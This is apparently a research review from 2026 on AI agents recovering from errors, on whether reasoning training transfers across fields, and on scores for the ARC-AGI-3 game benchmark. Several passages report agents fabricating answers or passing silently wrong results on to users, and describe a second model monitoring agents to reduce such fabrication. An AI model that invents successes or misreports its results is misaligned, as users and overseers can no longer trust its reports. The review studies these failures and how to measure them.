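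Agents still failed 40% of the runs in which they recovered from every labelled error. Some may have run out of steps or been unable to finish the task, but the labellers may also have missed silent mistakes that the agents didn't notice. If so, the true recovery rate is lower than 52%.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are always easy to fix. An agent that had learned from the first error might not have repeated it.

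Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, report a much lower figure for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps on two sets of tool-use tasks. The model's size probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also count errors differently. ReInBench treats repeated failed attempts as one error, while Li and Cai count every erroneous step. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one step and fixes it, then repeats a different mistake in each of its last four steps. Its recovery rate is 50% by ReInBench's method (one error in two) but 20% by Li and Cai's (one erroneous step in five). The tasks differed as well, and Li and Cai relied on a single model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to find the errors. The gap between 52% and 18.7% therefore doesn't measure how much better one set of agents is than the other.

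### Told what is wrong and still wrong

To recover from an error, a model must both notice it and act on what it knows. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the second step by giving models unusually good feedback. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer and, for some tests, a full worked solution to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The model being tested could try up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its context.

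Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. The researchers used o4-mini to classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got right. By that classification, Claude had received clear and accurate feedback on 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test and on whether Claude reasoned first.

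On hard maths problems, a model may understand a hint but be unable to do the work it calls for. That explains the multiple-choice results less well, because a model could have found the right answer by eliminating the options that feedback had ruled out. Instead, models often kept returning to the same one or two options. The researchers found no clear link between these failures and the models' confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

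*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. The models had to write text that obeyed exact rules, such as having a set number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, a program listed every rule the draft still broke, including how many words to add or cut. Each model attempted 480 tasks of each of three kinds, with up to eight revisions per task. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

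The best models of mid-2026 therefore have almost no trouble following exact corrections of this kind. *Feedback Friction* tested older models, so it is unclear whether newer ones make full use of hints about hard problems.

Among the weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more often (76%) than Qwen3 32B (56%), which is four times as large. Most failed attempts included a draft identical to an earlier one. To test whether the old drafts caused this repetition, the researchers removed them from the context once a model had begun repeating itself, but kept the current draft and its feedback. On the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B then stopped repeating itself at the next step 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%.

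Agents can also ignore corrections while they work. *Wink* (2026) describes software that detects when coding agents go off course and tells them how to recover. When agents still failed to recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the instructions (37%).

General advice may not help either. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared advice on recovering from tool errors with a neutral reminder. In three comparisons, the advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points. In a later test, agents given a revised version of the advice succeeded in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback.

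### Going back to a saved state

An agent may build a lot of work on a mistake before noticing it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. By step 7, the agent had made the mistake that decided the outcome in half of the runs. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never got back on track, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of trouble.

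Agents may also notice a mistake without repairing its effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a third of them, the agents detected a fault but never removed its effects. These cases show that failure to notice faults was not the only obstacle, although successful repairs would be rare in any collection of failed runs.

A harness can make it much easier for an agent to undo mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note.

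In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library of astronomy software and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the image files were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The agent ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. When it could only continue from there, it made new broken files that didn't match the originals, and it passed nine of the ten checks. When it restarted from the beginning after each failure, it got the original files back but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 restarts passed every check. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point before cataloguing, kept the repairs, chose the right mode and passed all ten checks.

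On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only carry on and 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind. The researchers also took 50 stuck runs and continued identical copies of each with and without AgentRewind. Agents recovered in 30% of cases with it and 8% without it.

Restoring the context but not the files reduced success to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that never went back. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed a mistake from an agent's history but left its consequences in the world. Leaving out the note also reduced success, to 51.2%.

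AgentRewind can restore only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't unsend an email or cancel a hotel booking. In these tests it also relied on a program that showed the agent which requirement it had failed. The researchers built the 82 tasks themselves and included many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which suits a method based on saved states. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a difference of four tasks.

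The model deserves some of the credit, since it decides when to go back, how far, and what to write in the note, but the software does the undoing. Adding AgentRewind to GPT-5.4 gained 25.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the 28.5-point lead GPT-5.4 had over GPT-5.4 mini without it. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Testing many models with and without saved states would help. If all of them gained about equally, most of the credit would belong to the software, whereas if only strong models gained, choosing well where to return would matter more.

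Agents sometimes recover with help from a second model. Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents, watch them for problems while a program checked their answers against the data their tools had returned. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The program was important, because in an early version that relied on Sonnet's judgement alone, 39 of the 118 rejections were of correct answers.

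### What a recovery test should compare

An agent's recovery rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to how it does from scratch. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents flawed work that another agent had declared complete, without telling them that anything was wrong. On one set of tasks, the flawed work typically passed 98% of the hidden tests. GPT-6-Sol completed 65.6% of these tasks from scratch but only 33.5% when it inherited the work. The other four models' completion rates fell by 21 to 54 percentage points. Every agent inspected the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started over.

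Starting over isn't always better, though. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) points out that a restart can discard useful edits, while continuing may preserve the reasoning that misled the agent. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites a system in which restarting from scratch raised the share of coding problems solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while a new attempt that could use the saved edits raised it to 71.8%.

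A fair comparison of restarting and carrying on also gives both the same remaining budget. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) did this for 30 failing runs, and restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. The researchers picked runs in which restarting looked promising, so the advantage is probably smaller in general.

A sound test needs both planted and natural errors. With planted errors, every agent faces the same problem, and the tester knows about the silent ones. Natural errors show what agents actually get wrong, which may be harder for them to catch, as Tsui found with models' own mistakes. For planted errors, the hotel booking could provide these comparisons:

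| Starting point | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- |
| The correct date | How often the agent fails without any planted error |
| The wrong date, with a warning from the site | Recovery from a visible error |
| The wrong date, with no warning | How much recovery depends on the warning |
| The wrong date, and a message saying so | Whether the agent can repair an error it knows about |
| No booking, with the same number of steps left | Whether starting afresh would have worked better |

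Tests of error recovery need fault-free runs as a baseline. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs reached the state of a fault-free run, just 3.7 percentage points lower. Silently wrong results also barely changed the final state (60.4%), partly because agents often just passed the wrong value on to the user. A test should therefore also grade what the agent reports, and treat an admitted failure differently from an invented success.

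A fresh start is easy to define for code, because a tester can restore the original files. It is harder to define if the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, because a new attempt in the real world would begin with less money. The test's designers would have to specify whether the new agent gets the original budget or only what remains.

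## Does training in one field improve ability in others?

Most open research on reinforcement learning for reasoning uses mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Training in one field often raises scores in others, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model, and part of the gain comes from learning to present answers in the format a grading program requires.

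### A grid of training and tests

Suppose researchers train three copies of a model, one on maths, one on coding and one on puzzles, using the same method and the same number of problems for each. They then give the same tests to all three and to a fourth copy without this training. The scores in this example are invented.

| Copy | Maths test | Coding test | Puzzle test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
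| Untrained | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Trained on maths | 60% | 56% | 14% |
| Trained on coding | 46% | 65% | 11% |
| Trained on puzzles | 48% | 45% | 50% |

Each row shows the effects of one kind of training, and each column shows which kinds of training help with one test. In this example, every kind of training helps with maths, but only puzzle training helps much with puzzles. Puzzle training also lowers the coding score, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

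A transfer ratio summarises a row in one number:

transfer ratio = average gain in the other fields / gain in the trained field.

The maths copy gained 20 points in maths and an average of 5 elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.25. The puzzle copy gained 8 points in maths, more than the coding copy did, but its ratio is only about 0.04. Its loss in coding cancels most of the maths gain, and the small average that remains is divided by its 40-point gain in puzzles.

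The ratio can also be misleadingly high, which makes it much easier to misread than the full grid. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B on maths and calculated a "Transferability Index", a version of the ratio that measures each gain as a percentage of the starting score. On four other reasoning tests, a copy that learned by imitation had an index of 741.5 and a copy that learned by reinforcement had 79.6, although the reinforcement copy did better on three of the four. The imitation copy had improved little at maths, so its gains elsewhere were divided by a small number. Its score on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans, had also risen from 10.7% to 69.3%, which counts as a gain of 548% and outweighs its losses on two of the other tests.

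### Which fields benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, June 2025). Maths, code and science scores rose after training in other fields. Scores on logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables rose little unless the model had trained on them. The researchers suggest that the models' original training data already contained a great deal of maths, code and science, so practice at almost any reasoning could draw out that knowledge. Even in maths and code, training in other fields raised scores much less on the hardest tests than on the easy ones.

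*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) found a similar pattern in copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems. The table shows the gains in percentage points between the first and last steps of training.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
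| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training helped with maths almost as much as maths training did, but no other field raised the puzzle score by more than four points. Training in a second field could also undo earlier learning. A copy that trained on science and then on maths scored 25.4% on the science test, compared with 38.3% for one that trained only on science.

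Training on games can also improve maths. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of programs that generate practice problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6%, but its score on a set of visual pattern puzzles fell from 6.5% to 4.3%. In a separate experiment, training on some games raised the model's score on a game it had not practised from 0% to only 3.3%. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Base play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its average score on eight tests, mostly of maths, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

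Researchers disagree about which fields are best to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on six fields much like those in the June 2025 study. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for maths, which was one of the least useful fields for improving the others. Yet in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), maths was the most useful of four fields and raised general reasoning scores by 25.9 points.

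The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same maths training changed Qwen3's and Gemma-3's scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on the same kinds of generated maths problems. On an established maths test, Qwen2.5 gained 9.7 points and Llama 3.2 gained 1.1.

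### Why the puzzle results disagree

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, July 2025) reported that maths training raised the average puzzle score of the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 9.1% to as much as 24.1%. This seems to conflict with the grid above, in which maths training hardly affected puzzle performance.

Part of the conflict arises because the papers label their tests differently. One of the two tests in the July 2025 average consists of knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Maths training raised the score on these from 17.9% to 26.7%. Yang, Wang and colleagues also used knights-and-knaves puzzles, but labelled them "logic", and found almost the same gain, nine points. Their "puzzle" test is a different set, with 36 types of task.

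The other test in the average consists of zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The base model's score rose from 0.3% to 21.5% after maths training. But the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already learned to follow instructions scored 31.5% before maths training and 29.7% after it. Coding training raised the base model's score to 31.2%. The most likely explanation is that the base model could not follow the puzzles' instructions or lay out its answers, and that almost any training fixed this.

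Li, Pan and colleagues also showed how much the wording around a question can affect a model's score. After training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the base model scored 30.7% on zebra puzzles when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, and 0.6% when it began with a different one. Cheng and colleagues generated their own zebra puzzles and tested two models that other groups had trained on maths from the same base model. The models scored 1.0% and 0.6%.

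The harm to coding is just as hard to interpret. Training on competition maths lowered the base model's average on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests require short Python programs, so a general loss of coding ability can't explain the result. Training on an arithmetic game cut the base model's HumanEval score to 23.8%, but the version that already followed instructions lost only three points. The difficulty of the maths problems also matters. Cheng and colleagues found that a copy trained on harder problems scored 73.1% on HumanEval, compared with 82.3% for a copy trained on a mixture of difficulties.

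### New skill, hidden ability or answer format?

A model might do better in a field it wasn't trained in because it has learned a general skill, such as checking each case in turn. It might already have had the ability, and training made it use that ability more often. Or it might only have learned to put its final answer where the grading program can read it.

Suppose a model reasons correctly on 60 out of 100 problems in every field, but the grading program can't find its answer to 20 of those 60, so it scores 40%. Training in any one field could teach the model to mark its answers clearly, which would raise its score to 60% in every field without improving its reasoning.

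*Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how answer format affects measured transfer, describes an experiment in which accuracy rose far more under a strict grader, which accepted answers only in the trained format, than under a lenient one. A similar effect probably inflated the gains in the February 2026 grid. The untrained model scored only about 10% on the science test, GPQA, where guessing should score 25%. It scored about 40% on the maths test, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the same model at 71.6% on that test in *Where and What to Reward?*

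Better formatting can't explain all of the improvement, though. Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, one on maths and another on ordinary conversation, with a second model scoring how much people would probably like each conversational response. The conversation copy never received a correct answer to learn from, yet it did almost as well as the maths copy on maths (79.2% against 79.8%) and on the coding test HumanEval (82.3% against 82.9%, up from 58.5% before training). On the maths test, only 1.8% of answers before training were correct but in the wrong format, while 26.6% contained reasoning errors. Conversation training reduced the reasoning errors to 20.0%.

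Conversation practice probably didn't teach the model new mathematics, so this result suggests that training drew out an existing ability. Other experiments support that. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

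In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers had an untrained model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's first choice of word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models differed. Replacing about 4% of the text recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The untrained model could evidently write most of the text itself, but it did not choose the right step at a few critical points, and making those choices may be a large part of being good at maths.

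To test whether training taught a model a new skill, researchers can give the untrained version many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained version should eventually solve as many problems as the trained one. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six fields, and on competition maths the untrained version caught up at 64 attempts. It did not catch up on zebra puzzles, but those were among the training problems, so the model may have learned a new skill without transferring it to another field.

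Liu and colleagues make a more direct case for a general skill. They found examples of the model using the same methods, such as working case by case and calculating expected values, in both its games and its maths solutions. These methods are common in ordinary text, so the games may have made the model use them more often without teaching it new methods. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from the games. On present evidence, much of the transfer to maths comes from existing ability and better formatting. Nobody has clearly shown that training in one field creates a new skill that works in others.

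### Imitation and reinforcement

The training method also affects transfer. Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other made its own attempts and was rewarded when its final answer was right.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
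| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies improved greatly at maths, but the copy trained by imitation got worse at coding and at following instructions. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it produces, so it tends to change the model less. In one example, the models were asked to write a resignation email. Imitation training changed how highly the model ranked 158 pieces of text in its answer, and reinforcement learning changed 14. Many of the words that imitation introduced, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", suit a maths solution better than an email.

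Some of these differences probably reflect answer format again. HaluEval is normally a yes-or-no test, so a score of 2.3% suggests unreadable answers more than an inability to spot invented facts. The large rise on ACPBench is suspicious for the same reason. Its questions normally offer a choice of answers, yet the untrained model scored only 10.7%.

Yin and colleagues found a similar contrast when training on conversations. Learning to imitate conversations lowered one copy's maths score from 71.6% to 46.2%, whereas reinforcement learning on conversation prompts raised another copy's score to 79.2%, although the two copies trained on different sets of prompts. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems. After imitation training, the share of true theorems it recognised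 as true fell from 27% to zero. Subsequent reinforcement learning raised this share to 65% when the model received credit only for a complete counterexample, but to 34% when it could also earn partial credit.

However, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good transfer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports losses outside the trained field with both methods. The copy of Qwen3 trained by imitation improved on knowledge and planning but got worse elsewhere.

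### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

For an agent, transfer also means handling new tools and rules. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained agents in one environment, such as a simulated web shop, and tested them in others. Most improved in the unfamiliar environments, but some got worse, and the result depended strongly on the test environment.

Transfer is easier when the environment stays the same. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), agents that practised about 800 command-line debugging and system tasks also improved at command-line data and numerical tasks, which they had not practised. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training Qwen3.5-27B on records of software engineering work raised its success rate on command-line tasks from 47.0% to 50.0%.

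Training a model on one task can make it worse at another that looks similar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six kinds of negotiation. Training on haggling in one online market raised its score in another from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on calendar negotiation made it much worse at job interviews.

The design of the training environment may affect how well skills transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better when their training environments gave them more information and required more planning. Adding small irrelevant details to what the agents saw in training also improved their performance elsewhere, presumably because they learned to ignore such details.

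### Do abilities rise together?

Most controlled results come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't retrain leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and these models have been trained on so much that it is hard to find a field their training didn't cover. The evidence about them is therefore mostly observational. Researchers compare many models' scores to see whether those that do well in one field also do well in others.

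Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination accounts for about half the variation, and the main benchmarks all contribute positively to it. Epoch calls it general capability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares such a factor in AI to the *g* factor in psychology, which describes the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well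 on others.

A general factor in benchmark scores doesn't prove that learning transfers between fields. Suppose a company adds new coding data and new legal data every year, and its models' scores rise from 40% to 60% to 80% in coding and from 30% to 50% to 70% in law. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even if the coding data didn't improve the law scores. Epoch contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives every score, with a "contingent" world, in which developers make each improvement separately, but benchmark scores look much the same in both.

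The correlations may also be too high. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so mixing old and new models makes very different tests seem related. Many models also lack scores on some tests. For the component analysis, Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the results look more uniform than they are.

Epoch found a second, much weaker pattern in which Claude models from 2024 and 2025 tended to be better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than their general capability would predict. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not also made its models exceptional at maths. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders rarely know which tasks those are.

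## Can a model learn an unfamiliar task as it goes?

To test a model on a task that no developer has trained for, testers can invent one and keep it secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games with no instructions or stated goal. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software managed its memory.

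### The speed of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, set out the idea behind the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He argued that a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two people play a new card game equally well, but one needed ten hands to learn it and the other needed a thousand. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

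Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A puzzle takes people about 30 seconds. Making language models larger hardly helped, and scores stayed low until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made rapid progress in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about five minutes. Both tests are now close to solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, though the foundation believes that leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles.

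### A game without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The controls are up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, but nothing explains what they do or what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with other ideas. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way round and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern.

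The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them in no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too alike. They also had software play at random, and required that no level after the first could be solved by a million random moves.

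Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It guards another 55 more closely for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently, so practice on the public games should help little.

To check that people could play the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates. Ten people attempted each game in the test, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on first seeing it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester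 scored 48%.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs to complete each level. The foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. The agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions.

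| Actions the agent takes | h/a | Level score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.5, reduced to 1.15 | 132% |
| 30 | 1 | 100% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.2 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error more heavily, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. The foundation stops an agent once it reaches five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level is always worth at least 4%. Capping the ratio at 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper's text gives the highest level score as 115%, but its formula squares the cap, which gives 132%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

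Later levels carry more weight. For a game with five levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min((1 + 2 + … + k)/15, (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ)/15).

Because of the first term, an agent that completes three levels of a game can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however quick it is. The final score is the average over all the games. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.4%.

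These rules are somewhat more generous than the ones the foundation announced in March. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the March baseline was the second-best of ten people, and beating it earned nothing extra.

### From below 1% to the ceiling

The table shows how quickly scores on the hidden games rose. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The last column gives a model's best score with another harness, if that score was higher. The figures come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on single models, such as *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

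| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Best score in another harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
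| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The best scores are now too close to 100% to rank the leading models. Under the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Many smaller models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle supplies all the examples the solver needs, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to decide what to try. Being good at the first evidently doesn't make a model good at the second, although poor memory management could account for some of the gap.

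### What went wrong in the spring

To find out why the early models did so badly, the foundation reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games, along with the models' written reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

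Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule it could use. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour the paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Models compared other games to Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions testing moves that would have made sense in those games.

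Even winning a level could mislead a model about a game's rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus assumed that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, some of them right, but didn't commit to any. In a game built around mirror images, it named the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because the normal test didn't show its reasoning, so the foundation had to use a special mode that drew out explanations.

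### Forgetting between moves

A model's weights don't change while it plays a game, so whatever it learns about the game has to be in its context when it chooses the next action. If the harness removes that text from the context, the model has to learn the same thing again.

OpenAI found in July that the official harness was discarding its models' private reasoning after each action, keeping only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise older messages instead of deleting them (known as compaction), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

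Some of GPT-5.5's failures in the spring may therefore have come from lost memory, since it is hard to infer a rule from two observations if the reasoning about the first is gone by the time the second arrives. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol still fell well short of a full score on the easier public games with its memory restored. On the hidden games in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

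Since Astra's release, the foundation has reported two scores, one from the standard harness and one from the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so its score compares models under equal conditions, including how well each one selects what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools to preserve a model's hidden reasoning and compact its history. Its score shows how well the model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

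| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning-effort setting, and at lower cost. In the standard harness, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. One possible explanation is that a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its reply, which the harness carries forward, while at low effort it does some of that work in private reasoning, which is then lost.

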